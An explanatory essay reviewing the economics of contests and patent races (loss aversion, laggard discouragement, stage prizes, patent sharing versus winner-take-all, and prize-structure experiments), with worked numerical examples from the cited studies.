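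Their proof does not cover contestants whose abilities come from different distributions, as they do when everyone agrees on a likely favourite. The question matters less in very large contests, where Olszewski and Siegel's results hold whether or not contestants know one another's abilities.

### Small differences in ability

*The optimal allocation of prizes in tournaments of heterogeneous agents* (Balafoutas, Dutcher and colleagues, 2012) adds small differences in ability to Lazear and Rosen's model. Many pay scales are equally good for the firm when workers are identical, but these differences make some better than others.

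The best pay scale has two levels, and in a wide range of cases only a few people at the bottom get the lower one. A slightly weaker worker has a poor chance of being the top performer but a good chance of avoiding last place, so this scale discourages him less than one that rewards only the top performer. The firm can also pay less in total and still persuade the weakest worker to join.

To set the pay, the firm needs to know the workers' average ability and the weakest worker's ability, but not who the weakest worker is. The result is an approximation that holds only when differences in ability are small. For larger differences, Balafoutas and colleagues cite earlier work by Robert Akerlof and Richard Holden. In one version of Akerlof and Holden's model, a special reward for the top performer works better than a penalty for the worst when abilities are far enough apart. This agrees with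 Minor's finding that large differences favour the first prize.

### People who hate losing

People often mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. Mermer (2022), in *Over-workers and Drop-Outs in Competitions*, adds loss aversion to Moldovanu and Sela's model. Contestants in this version compare what they get with what they expected, so someone who had high hopes of a prize is more disappointed to miss it.

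For someone who wins a prize of d with probability P and otherwise gets nothing, the chance is worth:

[P − θP(1 − P)] · d

The first term is the usual average winnings. The second is the expected disappointment, and θ measures how strongly the person feels it.

With a prize of 100 and a θ of 1.5, raising the chance of winning from 70 to 80 per cent is worth 17.5 to this person, compared with 10 to someone who cares only about the money. Raising it from 10 to 20 per cent makes the person slightly worse off, because the added disappointment from higher hopes outweighs the extra expected winnings. Strong contestants therefore work harder than the standard model predicts, and weak ones work less. If loss aversion is strong enough, the weakest make no effort. Mermer notes that experiments have found this split between people who overwork and people who give up.

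A second prize can bring back some of the competitors who dropped out. Suppose someone has a 10 per cent chance of coming first and a 30 per cent chance of coming second. If the winner takes the whole prize of 100, competing is worth −3.5 to this person, even before any effort. If the top two get 50 each, it is worth 2. Splitting the prize also makes the strongest contestants try less hard, so total effort can rise or fall.

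Mermer finds that loss aversion can make several prizes best even where the standard model favours a single prize. The case for sharing is stronger when contestants are more numerous, more loss-averse and closer in ability. Mermer agrees with Minor about closeness in ability, and both assume that contestants don't know their rivals' abilities.

*Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (Ryvkin and Wu, 2026) studies identical contestants who can choose to stay out. The organiser knows that costs are convex but not their exact shape, and wants to maximise effort in the worst case. The best plan is to give everyone the same prize except the person who comes last. That person should get nothing if θ is 1 or less, and a positive prize that grows with θ if it is above 1. Only people who enter can collect this last-place prize, which in a two-person contest is the second-place payoff.

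Even then, the best bottom prize is too small to make everyone enter. As θ rises, each contestant becomes less likely to enter, even though the prize for last place rises too. A larger bottom prize would attract more contestants, but the money would have to come from the higher prizes, which would give those who entered less reason to work.

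## What keeps a laggard going once a race is under way?

In the contests described so far, everyone chose their effort before anybody was ahead. Research usually takes longer, and firms can often see who is ahead and stop spending when their prospects look poor. Drugov and Ryvkin found no robust basis for the discouragement effect in contests with a single choice of effort, but in a race that unfolds in steps, the effect can be so strong that a tiny lead ends the competition.

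### Why a small lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, showed how this happens. In its simplest model, two firms pursue the same patent, and one starts slightly earlier. Both spend the same amount per month, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. The patent would repay one firm's costs, but if both firms carried on until one succeeded, both would lose money on average.

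The later firm could get lucky and make the discovery first, but it can't overtake its rival in experience. If both carry on, their chances improve as they learn, and the earlier firm is the first to have enough experience to expect a profit even if its rival never leaves. It will then stay to the end, so the later firm, which still expects a loss, has to quit. Both can work this out in advance, so the later firm never starts. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a very small number, because any lead is enough.

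Harris and Vickers (1985) reached a similar result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, in which two competitors take turns moving towards a finishing line. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each, and moving a distance d in one turn costs d². The leader is 9 from the line, the laggard is 11 from it, and it is the laggard's turn. Finishing at once would cost the laggard 121, more than the prize is worth. If it goes only part of the way, the leader can finish on the next turn at a cost of 81 and still gain 19. The laggard therefore quits, and the leader can finish more slowly, in three turns of 3 at a total cost of 27.

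In his thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) calls a position like the leader's a "safety zone". A competitor can be in one without being closer to the finish line. If the prize were worth 64 to a competitor 9 away from the line and 121 to one 10 away, the one further back would win, because only for that competitor would the prize be worth the cost of finishing in a single turn.

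### How a laggard can get back in front

Fudenberg and colleagues found that a follower stays in only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite, which they call leapfrogging. A follower can leapfrog by getting lucky in an early stage. Suppose a firm has to make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable one. A firm with less experience may make the preliminary invention first, and the old leader may then have to quit. Both firms can therefore have a reason to compete in the first stage, even if only one continues to the second.

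A laggard can also catch up if the leader doesn't notice its progress in time to respond. In another of their models, firms learn about each other's progress only at the end of each period. A firm can walk (one step per period) or sprint (two steps), and sprinting costs more than twice as much. If both reach the end in the same period, the firm with more total progress gets the patent. If they are tied, each has an even chance of getting it.

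Suppose the patent is worth 100, walking costs 8 a period and sprinting costs 20. The leader has one step left and the laggard has two. If the leader were sure to walk, the laggard would sprint, since a 50 per cent chance of winning 100 is worth more than 20. If the leader were sure to sprint, the laggard would quit, and the leader would be wasting money by sprinting. Both therefore have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium the leader sprints 60 per cent of the time, while the laggard sprints 24 per cent of the time and otherwise quits.

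A laggard two or more steps behind quits because it can't draw level with one sprint, and a more valuable patent doesn't change that. In Fudenberg and colleagues' equations, a bigger prize can reduce the expected effort of a laggard one step behind, although they write that a larger reward increases the follower's effort. If the patent is worth 150, the leader sprints 73 per cent of the time and the laggard only 16 per cent. A bigger prize does let firms compete when they are further from the finish. The shorter the delay in getting news about rivals, the smaller the lead that makes a follower quit.

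Vickers's thesis also includes a race in which luck affects every stage. The first firm to complete all its stages wins, and working faster improves the chance of completing the next one soon. For a prize worth 1, he calculated these efforts, which also give the laggard's chance of winning:

| Stages left for leader and laggard | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
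| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 6% |

Both the laggard and the leader slow down as the gap between them widens. Harris and Vickers (1987) found this pattern in *Racing with Uncertainty*, as did Grossman and Shapiro (1987) in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, where both firms speed up again if the follower catches up. In Harris and Vickers's model, the laggard never stops completely, though it might if it had to pay a fixed cost to stay in the race.

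### Paying a laggard to finish

Suppose a laggard has a 5 per cent chance of first place and would have to spend another 12 to finish. What it has already spent doesn't matter, because quitting won't bring the money back.

| Prizes | Average reward for finishing | Reward minus the 12 | Reward for quitting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for first, nothing for second | 5 | −7 | 0 | Quits |
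| 80 and 20, for finishers only | 23 | 11 | 0 | Continues |
| 80 and 20, second prize paid even to a quitter | 23 | 11 | 20 | Quits |

In the lower two rows, the laggard has a 5 per cent chance of 80 and a 95 per cent chance of 20, which average 23. The prizes are the same in both rows, but the laggard stays in the race only if it has to earn the second prize.

If L is the second prize and the total stays at 100, the gain from continuing instead of quitting is:

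earned: 0.9L − 7

unearned: −0.1L − 7

An earned second prize of about 7.8 is enough to keep this laggard going. No unearned second prize, however large, would keep it in the race. Raising an unearned prize gives the laggard more reason to quit, because the money comes out of the first prize, which it still has a small chance of winning.

However, a laggard might finish slowly and collect its 20 without ever threatening the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues' two-speed race can show whether this happens. The leader again has one step left and the laggard two, and the laggard can still collect an earned second prize if it finishes late.

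| Prizes | Leader sprints | Laggard sprints | Otherwise the laggard | Average spending by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 60% | 24% | Quits | 20 |
| 80 and 20, unearned | 33% | 40% | Quits | 20 |
| 80 and 20, earned | 87% | 40% | Walks to the finish | 36 |

With the unearned second prize, the leader has less to lose and sprints less often. The laggard tries to catch up more often, and their combined spending doesn't change.

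The earned prize makes both the leader and the laggard spend more, even though it narrows the prize gap from 100 to 60. The laggard can walk to the finish for 16 and collect 20. Sprinting costs only 4 more than walking, so even a small chance of catching the leader makes sprinting worthwhile. The leader then has to sprint most of the time to keep that chance small.

This works only if the laggard is close enough to the finish. With three steps left, it would have to spend 24 to collect 20, so it would quit.

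### Prizes along the way

An organiser can also award a prize for each stage, so that a laggard always has something to win soon. Konrad and Kovenock (2006) studied such prizes in *Multi-battle contests*. In their model, two players fight a series of battles, the player who puts in more effort wins each one, and the first to win a set number of battles gets the final prize.

Suppose the players are equally able, the final prize is 100 and the first to win three battles gets it. Konrad and Kovenock's formulas give the average effort in the next battle, with and without a prize of 10 for winning it:

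| State of the race | Total effort, no battle prize | Total effort, battle prize of 10 | Laggard's chance of winning the battle, with the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 110 | 50% |
| Laggard one win behind | 0 | 5.5 | 4.5% |
| Laggard two wins behind | 0 | 10 | 50% |

Without battle prizes, the first battle decides the race because the loser gives up. Winning the second battle would only bring the laggard level, and level players compete so hard that they break even on average, so drawing level is worth nothing.

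When each battle has its own prize, every battle is worth fighting, but the laggard does better when it is two wins behind than when it is one behind. If the laggard is two behind, the leader would keep its advantage even after losing the battle, so both compete only for the battle prize of 10. If the laggard is one behind, the leader could lose its advantage and fights hard to keep it.

Konrad and Kovenock say that a player who is far behind may still have a considerable chance of winning the final prize, but this depends on the size of the battle prizes. In this example, a player who is two wins down has to win three battles, with chances of 50, 4.5 and 50 per cent, so its chance of winning overall is about 1 per cent. Even if each battle prize were as large as the final prize, that chance would be only about 6 per cent. Battle prizes are much more reliable at keeping the laggard working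 than at restoring its chance of winning overall.

Battle prizes spread effort over more of the race, but they don't increase the total effort a given amount of prize money produces. Equal players break even on average over the whole race, so their total effort equals the total prize money, whether the organiser pays it at the end or along the way.

Konrad and Kovenock suggest that the equivalent of a battle prize in research could be knowledge gained from a completed stage or lower costs in a firm's other work. Grossman and Shapiro considered a more formal version, in which the government grants patents for intermediate results.

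Stage prizes can also bring effort forward without increasing it. *Sequential contests with first and secondary prizes* (Iluz and Sela, 2018) models a two-stage contest in which first-stage effort counts towards both a secondary prize and the main one, but costs more than second-stage effort. Suppose the main prize is 100, the secondary prize is 20, and a unit of effort costs 1.5 early and 1 late. In the lottery version of the model, each player puts in 10 units early and 15 late. Without the secondary prize, each would still put in 25 units, but all of them late. With the secondary prize and an early cost of only 1.1, both would put in all their effort early.

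A player who falls behind in this contest doesn't give up. If the secondary prize is worth 20 to one player and 10 to the other, the first puts in about 8.9 units of effort early and the second about 4.4. The second then makes up the whole difference in the final stage. Late effort is easy and the leader can't respond before the contest ends, so a small lead doesn't discourage the player who is behind.

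Handicaps can also keep a laggard interested. Barbieri and Serena (2022), in *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players*, find that effort in a best-of-three contest between equals is highest when the organiser favours the loser of the first match in the second, by just enough to give both players an even chance of winning it. If the organiser has to set the handicaps in advance, it should favour one player in the first match and the other in the second, which makes a deciding match more likely. Handicaps need an organiser who can change the rules, but a market can supply stage prizes without one if customers already pay for unfinished work.

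### Hiding who has succeeded

Competitors may also quit because nobody is making progress and the project starts to look impossible. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015) study this problem in *Contests for Experimentation*. In their model, an organiser has a fixed prize and needs only one success. The organiser chooses how to divide the prize and whether to announce successes as they happen. Only contestants who succeed get paid, so a share of the prize is an earned payoff.

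Suppose two researchers have two rounds to solve a problem, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it has a solution. If a solution exists, a researcher who works for a round finds it 60 per cent of the time. Each round of work costs 9 and the prize is 100. The organiser wants a researcher who fails in the first round to try again.

In a public winner-take-all contest, both contestants learn that neither has succeeded, and the chance that a solution exists falls to 14 per cent. Another attempt would be worth only 5.8 to each if both tried again, and only 8.3 to one even if the other quit, so both stop.

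The organiser could instead keep successes secret until the end and divide the prize equally between everyone who succeeds. For a researcher who has failed, there is then a 17 per cent chance that the rival has succeeded. In that case a solution exists, and another attempt has a 60 per cent chance of earning 50, so it is worth 30. There is an 83 per cent chance that the rival has failed too, in which case another attempt is worth 5.8. On average, another attempt is worth 9.9, which is more than its cost of 9, so both continue. The chance that at least one finds a solution rises from 42 to 49 per cent.

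Neither change works alone. The table shows what a second attempt is worth to a researcher who has failed, assuming that a rival who has also failed tries again. In the public contests, nobody has announced a success.

| | Winner takes all | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Successes announced | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Successes hidden | 4.8 | 9.9 |

Hiding successes in a winner-takes-all contest gives researchers less reason to continue, because the rival may already have won the prize. If the organiser shares the prize but announces successes, both researchers can still infer from the lack of an announcement that neither has found a solution.

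A drawback of hidden sharing is that some of the extra work goes into a problem the rival has already solved. With two contestants, Halac and colleagues' formulas imply that hidden sharing does better if someone who knew that the rival had succeeded would still find half the prize worth working for. The example meets this condition, since an attempt at half the prize is worth 30 and the cost is 9.

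A public winner-take-all contest does better than hidden sharing when work is expensive compared with the prize. Suppose everyone knows that a solution exists, and each round costs 40. A second attempt is worth 42 in the public contest, so both researchers continue. With hidden sharing it is worth only 34.8, which is less than it costs. Because everyone knows the problem can be solved, the organiser has no bad news to hide, and sharing only reduces the reward for success.

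An organiser can also combine the two designs, starting with a public winner-take-all contest and switching to hidden sharing if nobody has succeeded by a certain date. In a later version of the paper, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) consider a broader class of contests and find that it is best to share the prize and announce successes only after a certain number have occurred.

This kind of secrecy is hard to arrange in a market, where a firm usually has to reveal its success to sell anything. When successes are public and the prize is shared, a contestant can wait for a rival to show that the problem has a solution, then work for half the prize. In the example, if one researcher works in the first round, sitting out that round is worth about 12 to the other, compared with 10.9 for joining in.

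## When does a good second place turn a race into a waiting game?

If coming second pays nearly as well as coming first, each firm may prefer to let a rival do the expensive work, even when everyone knows that the problem can be solved. Economists call this a waiting game. Dasgupta (1988) considered it alongside the more familiar race to be first in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*.

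### A race with a payoff for the loser

Many models of innovation races build on a 1979 paper by Glenn Loury and a 1980 paper by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde. Loury's firms pay for all their research in advance, while Lee and Wilde's pay as they go and stop when somebody succeeds. In both models the winner takes everything. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) notes that most models still assume either a winner-take-all prize or a single innovation. Doraszelski's *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2008) gives the loser a payoff too.

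Two equally able firms seek the same discovery. Each chooses a pace of research, x, but when it succeeds also depends on luck. A firm working alone would take two years on average at a pace of 0.5, and one year at a pace of 1. Research costs x²/2 a year, so doubling the pace quadruples the annual cost. The race ends when one firm succeeds. That firm immediately receives W and the other receives L. The loser gets L however little research it has done, so L is an unearned second prize.

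Let V be what a firm can expect to earn from the race, after all future costs, while nobody has succeeded yet. Success replaces V with W, a gain of W − V. Each extra unit of pace adds one to the yearly rate at which the firm can expect that gain, and costs x. The firm speeds up until the two are equal:

x = W − V

A higher L raises V because the firm would get more if it lost. Winning then adds less, so the firm slows down.

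To find V, think of a place in the race as an asset. At an interest rate of r, it has to return rV a year. That return comes from the chance of winning and the chance of losing, minus the cost of research. If both firms work at pace x:

rV = x(W − V) + x(L − V) − x²/2

Replacing V with W − x gives an equation for the pace:

(3/2)x² − (W − L − r)x − rW = 0

The table shows the results for W = 1 and an interest rate of 10 per cent a year.

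| | Pace of each firm | Value of being in the race, V | Average wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 9 months |
| L = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 14 months |
| L = 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 17 months |
| L = 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 26 months |
| One firm with no rival | 0.36 | 0.64 | 33 months |

In every case, two firms make the discovery sooner than one, since either may succeed. But once L passes 0.64, each firm works more slowly than it would without a rival.

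A race becomes a waiting game when the loser's payoff, L, exceeds the value of searching alone, which is 0.64 here. The firm then benefits if its rival succeeds, so it can save money by leaving more of the work to the rival. If L is below 0.64, a rival's success hurts the firm, so it hurries to finish first. If L is exactly 0.64, losing is worth as much to the firm as carrying on alone, so having a rival doesn't change its pace.

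Suppose L is 1 and only one firm does research, at the solo pace of 0.36. That firm can expect to earn 0.64 after costs, and the idle firm 0.78. Each would therefore prefer the other to do the work. Neither stops completely in this model, because the first bit of research costs almost nothing. If keeping a laboratory open had a large fixed cost, both firms might wait.

Past research gives no advantage in this model, so the firms stay level until one succeeds. The model can show how hard evenly matched rivals work, but not whether a laggard would drop out.

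### Profit incentive and competitive threat

Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, explain the outcome of such races by two forces. The profit incentive is the firm's desire to earn the profits from innovating soon, which it would have even without a rival. The competitive threat is its reason to avoid being beaten.

In the example, the profit incentive is the pace a firm would choose with no rival, 0.36. The competitive threat is the pace it would choose if its rival were about to succeed. Its place in the race would then be worth hardly more than L, so the competitive threat is approximately the prize gap, W − L.

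A firm's actual pace lies between these two figures:

| L | Profit incentive | Competitive threat | Pace of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.23 |

When a rival speeds up, a firm also speeds up if the threat is larger than the profit incentive, but slows down if the profit incentive is larger. Doraszelski calls the first situation a preemption game and the second a waiting game.

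In the lottery contest, only the gap between the prizes affected effort. Here the size of the prizes also matters, because a delay postpones both. Raising W from 1 to 2 and L from 0 to 1 leaves the gap unchanged but increases each firm's pace from 0.70 to 0.77.

A bigger market also makes a waiting game less likely. If W rises from 1 to 10 while the cost of research stays the same, a firm with no rival works faster and gets the prize sooner. Searching alone is then worth 87 per cent of W, up from 64 per cent, so rivalry slows firms down only if L is above 87 per cent of W. With L at 64 per cent of the larger prize, each firm works at a pace of 2.6, about twice the 1.3 it would choose alone.

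The usual defence of patents is that the hope of a monopoly encourages people to invent. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley suggests another defence, that the fear of a rival getting the patent may motivate invention, or at least speed it up. If so, paying the loser removes part of what makes patents useful.

### Too much research or too little

When a firm speeds up, it hurts its rival if L is below V, because a loss becomes more likely, and helps its rival if L is above V, because the payoff comes sooner. Firms ignore these effects, so they do more research than would maximize their combined profits when L is below V, and less when L is above V.

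When L is 0, each firm in the example works at a pace of 0.70, although a pace of 0.27 would maximize their combined profit. When L is 1, each works at 0.23, below the profit-maximizing pace of 0.40. Doraszelski proves that firms switch from working too fast to working too slowly exactly where L equals V, which is again 0.64.

By 1983, Marion Stewart had studied innovation races that were not winner-take-all. If the winner and loser divide a fixed total of 1, the loser's share L reaches the switching point sooner, because each increase in L also lowers the winner's share W. Firms choose a pace of 0.70 in a winner-take-all race, 0.45 with an 80/20 split and 0.15 with an equal split. The pace that maximizes combined profits is 0.27 for every split, and the firms choose it when the split is about 64/36.

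The pace of research that is best for the firms may be too slow for society, because customers and other researchers also benefit from innovations. Doraszelski cites a 1977 study of 17 industrial innovations by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues, in which the median return was 56 per cent a year for society and 25 per cent for the innovator. Some racing that seems excessive from the firms' point of view may therefore be worthwhile for society. But some patents are worth less to society than to their owners, such as those that firms collect mainly to block competitors.

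### The case for letting a second inventor share

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray invented the telephone at roughly the same time. In such cases, patent law may prevent the inventor who misses the patent from using their own invention. Copyright and trade secrecy are less strict because they forbid copying but allow independent work that arrives at the same result.

IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) estimates that 10 to 11 per cent of patents result from races. The losers are almost three times as likely as the winners to abandon their invention. Those that continue have to find a technical way around the winner's patent, so second place still has some value, but that value is harder to obtain.

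De Meza, La Manna and McLeod (1989) argued in *The case for permissive patents* that the law should allow several prizes. They thought even abolishing patents might be an improvement, because late finishers would earn more.

La Manna's *Patents, Market Structure, and Welfare* describes how a sharing system could work. The patent office would wait for a set period after the first application before awarding any patents. Anyone who applied for the same invention during that period would also get a patent. The office would keep applications secret until the award, so later applicants could not copy earlier ones.

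La Manna compares this permissive system with the usual one by how much each harms customers. A monopolist charges so much that some people don't buy, even though they would pay more than the product costs to make. Economists call this lost benefit deadweight loss. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and two sellers each decide how much to produce, together they earn 89 per cent of a monopolist's profit but cause 44 per cent of the deadweight loss. Ignoring interest, a shared patent that lasts an eighth longer than an exclusive one gives inventors the same total profit and causes half the deadweight loss.

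This argument assumes that patents can be lengthened, that each additional unit of the product costs the same to make, and that demand does not curve too sharply. If large-scale production is much cheaper, a single seller may be better. An exclusive patent can also be better if its length is fixed and research usually fails, because it attracts more firms and so raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

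*The Independent-Invention Defense in Intellectual Property* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 1998) considers what happens if independent inventors can use what they invent. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100, two sellers would earn 44 each, three would earn 25 each, and research costs each firm 30. With an exclusive patent, three firms enter the race, because a one-in-three chance of 100 is worth more than 30. They spend 90 in total, and customers get one seller. If independent inventors can share the market, only two firms enter, because a third would reduce each firm's earnings to 25, less than the cost of research. The two spend 60 in total, and customers get two competing sellers.

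Sharing can lower prices even if nobody duplicates the invention. A patent holder who fears a second inventor can license the technology to other firms, which brings the price down until independent research is no longer profitable. Maurer and Scotchmer show that the holder can still recover its costs, as long as duplicating the invention costs about as much as making it did.

In *Prior User Rights*, Shapiro (2005) studies two firms that choose how likely they are to succeed. Sharing lowers the reward when both succeed, so both do less research. Shapiro finds that sharing is still best for society if patents are the right length and a monopoly causes more deadweight loss per pound of profit than two sellers do. With linear demand, a monopoly causes twice as much.

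Another advantage of sharing in Shapiro's analysis is that it gives firms more reason to try different approaches, because succeeding together with a rival pays less than it did before. It also cuts the rewards most for inventions that several firms are likely to make, which are often the ones with high profits relative to their cost. The main drawback is that inventors who can safely go on using an unpatented idea have more reason to keep it secret.

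Henry (2010), in *Runner-up Patents*, proposes that later inventors share the patent if they finish within a set time of the first. Policymakers could then adjust the length of this window as well as the length and breadth of the patent. Henry accepts that sharing may weaken the incentive to do research, but finds that the benefits of competition outweigh this under very general conditions.

### The case for winner-take-all

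Denicolò and Franzoni (2010) argue in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races* that sharing the prize may turn the race into a waiting game and encourage firms to repeat research a rival has already finished. When they include both effects, winner-take-all is better than sharing in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

The models on the other side largely leave out the choice between hurrying and waiting. La Manna's firms pay a fixed amount at the start, so they can't slow down. In Maurer and Scotchmer's model, any firm that pays is certain to succeed, and the date of the invention doesn't matter. They warn that if larger rewards bring inventions sooner, sharing could delay inventions. Shapiro's firms can do less research, but all successes come at the same time, so a firm can't hold off until it sees what its rival finds.

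In *Rewarding Innovation Efficiently* (2011), Denicolò and Franzoni also criticise the test that compares deadweight loss with profit. The test treats all profit as an incentive to innovate, but the loser's share is a "consolation prize" that makes winning less urgent. Two sellers may together earn 89 per cent of a monopolist's profit, but if they split it equally whoever finishes first, the competitive threat is zero because neither earns more by winning.

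In the innovation race, suppose the patent never expires, a monopoly is worth 1, and two sellers would earn 0.44 each. If the law allows duplication, the loser can continue its research after the winner's discovery and enter the market when it succeeds. L is now the value of continuing, minus the cost of the extra research. W is lower because the winner's monopoly lasts only until the loser finishes.

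| Rule | W | L | Pace of each firm before the discovery | Average wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive patent | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 9 months |
| Duplication allowed, at full cost | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 19 months |
| Duplication allowed, at a tenth of the cost | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 30 months |
| Free and immediate copying | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 42 months |

V is about 0.30 in every row because the firms save on research about as much as they lose in profits. L is below V in the first two rows, so the firms race, but above V in the last two, where the race has become a waiting game. The change comes when duplicating the discovery costs about a third as much as making it.

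Denicolò and Franzoni are therefore right that sharing can slow research a lot. Allowing duplication doubles the wait for the discovery, even when the loser pays the full cost of repeating the research. Their concern about wasted spending is weaker in this example. The loser's repeated research costs about 0.06 on average in present value, but total research spending still falls from 0.32 to 0.20 because both firms race less hard before the discovery.

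Slower discovery can be better for society. With straight-line demand, the combined benefit to firms and customers is 1.07 under the exclusive patent and between 1.26 and 1.29 under the other three rules. Research is quick relative to the interest rate here, so customers lose little by waiting and gain a lot from lower prices. The patent also never expires, which makes the monopoly unusually harmful.

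If the market is a tenth as valuable and research costs the same, discoveries take much longer and delay matters more. The exclusive patent and full-cost duplication then both yield a benefit of about 0.68 times the monopoly's value, and free copying yields 0.62. The case for sharing is strongest when research is cheap relative to the prize and duplication is expensive, while exclusive rights do better when research is expensive relative to the prize and discoveries are easy to copy.

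### Paying rivals to work or to wait

Patent sharing and cheap imitation both raise L, but they reward different behaviour. Under La Manna's system, a firm earns the second prize by making the invention itself before it can learn what the first applicant did. Cheap imitation pays a firm that has done nothing until its rival succeeds. It also takes customers from the winner, so it narrows the prize gap by lowering the winner's payoff as well as raising L.

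Letting losers finish after the discovery, as in the second row of the table, falls somewhere in between. The loser has to do the research but can wait to start until the winner has succeeded. Vermont (2006), in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement*, would prevent this by protecting only those who complete the invention before they have notice that someone else has made it. Henry's time window also limits late starts, because a firm that has done little research before the discovery will probably miss the deadline. A shorter window gives less reason to wait but also shuts out more genuine inventors who are slightly late.

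A court would have to tell inventors from imitators. Maurer and Scotchmer describe how software firms put engineers in "clean rooms", give them a written description of what to build, and monitor them to make sure they don't see a rival's work. This can stop the engineers from copying a design, but not from learning that it exists. Maurer and Scotchmer give the atomic bomb as an example of an invention whose success alone revealed valuable information. They argue that this is unusual, because developers normally know that a product is possible, and the hard part is building it on time and within budget.

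In *When should a winner take all, or pay some?*, Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel study two firms that decide when to enter a new market, with different costs for innovating and imitating. Depending on those costs, the firms either rush to be first or wait for each other. Waiting is more likely when demand is growing fast and is hard to predict. The industry's total value is highest at an intermediate imitation cost, where firms neither rush nor wait, so making imitation as expensive as possible isn't necessarily best. When customers' benefits are also counted, the best imitation cost may make firms either rush or wait, but it is never zero.

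## What happens when real contests share the prize?

Researchers can test models of prize sharing by giving two groups the same task and the same total prize money but splitting it differently. Few have done this for innovation. In a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) found little empirical evidence on how prizes affect innovation. They judged that a single prize is probably better than several in a one-off contest.

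### One prize or ten

For *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) ran a contest with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher Scientific, a large life-sciences company. Entrants had a weekend to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories access good medical equipment. The contest was open to the company's employees, staff of other local technology firms and students. Of the 184 people who signed up, 93 competed alone and the rest formed 39 teams.

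After sign-up closed, Graff Zivin and Lyons randomly assigned the entrants to two contests, each with $15,000 in prizes. In one, the best project won everything. In the other, the winner got $6,000, the runner-up got $3,000, and third through tenth place got smaller prizes, down to $600. Six industry experts scored the projects. According to NBER's summary of the study, *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* (2020), the judges did not know which contest a project came from.

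| | One prize | Ten prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entrants who submitted a project | 33% | 30% |
| Average novelty rank (higher is better) | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Average overall rank | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Projects in the single-prize contest ranked 23 per cent higher for novelty. If the prizes made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. The gap in overall rank could easily be due to chance. The single prize had no clear advantage in any of the other four qualities the judges scored, such as functionality and ease of use.

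These averages come from only 42 projects. About 20 were in the ten-prize contest, so about half of those won something. A respectable project was nearly enough to win a prize in that contest, whereas a project in the other contest had to beat about 21 rivals. This difference in incentives is much bigger than the one created in a market when the runner-up gets some of the customers.

The single prize may have worked especially well for teams, but the evidence is weak. Teams were about 50 per cent more likely to submit a project when there was one prize, and their projects ranked 24 per cent higher for novelty. Individuals' projects also ranked higher, but by less, although NBER's summary attributes the whole gain in novelty to teams. With so few projects, a difference of this size between teams and individuals would arise by chance about 60 per cent of the time, and Graff Zivin and Lyons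 call the comparison exploratory.

Participants in both contests said they would prefer several prizes. Even the eventual winner of the $15,000 said so, in a survey before the results came out.

### Does a big first prize encourage risk?

Graff Zivin and Lyons think the single prize led people to take risks on unproven ideas. But they also found that people who liked risk did no better under the single prize than people who disliked it, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

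In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) test the explanation more directly with a laboratory experiment. Each participant's average score was fixed, so working harder could not raise it. Participants used an on-screen tool to choose how likely each possible score was. They could play safe or accept many low scores in return for an occasional very high one.

Suppose there are three contestants, the average score is 10 and no score can be below zero. If there is one prize, the model behind the experiment predicts scores from 0 to 30, and each contestant has a 29 per cent chance of scoring more than 15. If the top two get equal prizes, it predicts that nobody scores more than 15.

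The participants behaved largely as the model predicted. When the prizes were more top-heavy, they chose more spread-out scores, with a small chance of a very high result. Adding contestants without adding prizes had the same effect. Fang, Ke and colleagues also expected scores to spread out when a contest grew and the proportion of winners stayed the same, but they found no evidence of this.

In their model, a payment for coming last can also increase risk-taking. With prizes of 80, 20 and 0 in the example above, the highest score that anyone aims for is 24. Moving 10 from the first prize to the last raises that maximum to nearly 26, because a contestant who comes last now gets 10 instead of nothing.

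### When the same people compete again

Companies that regularly hold contests need losers to come back. Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann, in *Successive Open Innovation Contests and Incentives*, invited the same people to two online idea contests in a row. Half competed for a single prize, while in the other half the top 20 shared the same total amount.

The single prize produced significantly better ideas in the first contest, which agrees with Graff Zivin and Lyons's result. But only 37 per cent of that group took part again, compared with 50 per cent of the group with several prizes, according to the same researchers' article *The Hidden Pitfall of Innovation Prizes*. Those who had won nothing the first time also put in less effort and produced fewer ideas when they returned. In the second contest, the group with several prizes had the better ideas.

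Hofstetter and colleagues argue that winning a prize makes people feel they are good at the task, and that this feeling lasts into the next contest. If so, the money may not be essential. They suggest that encouraging comments or good ratings can have a similar effect.

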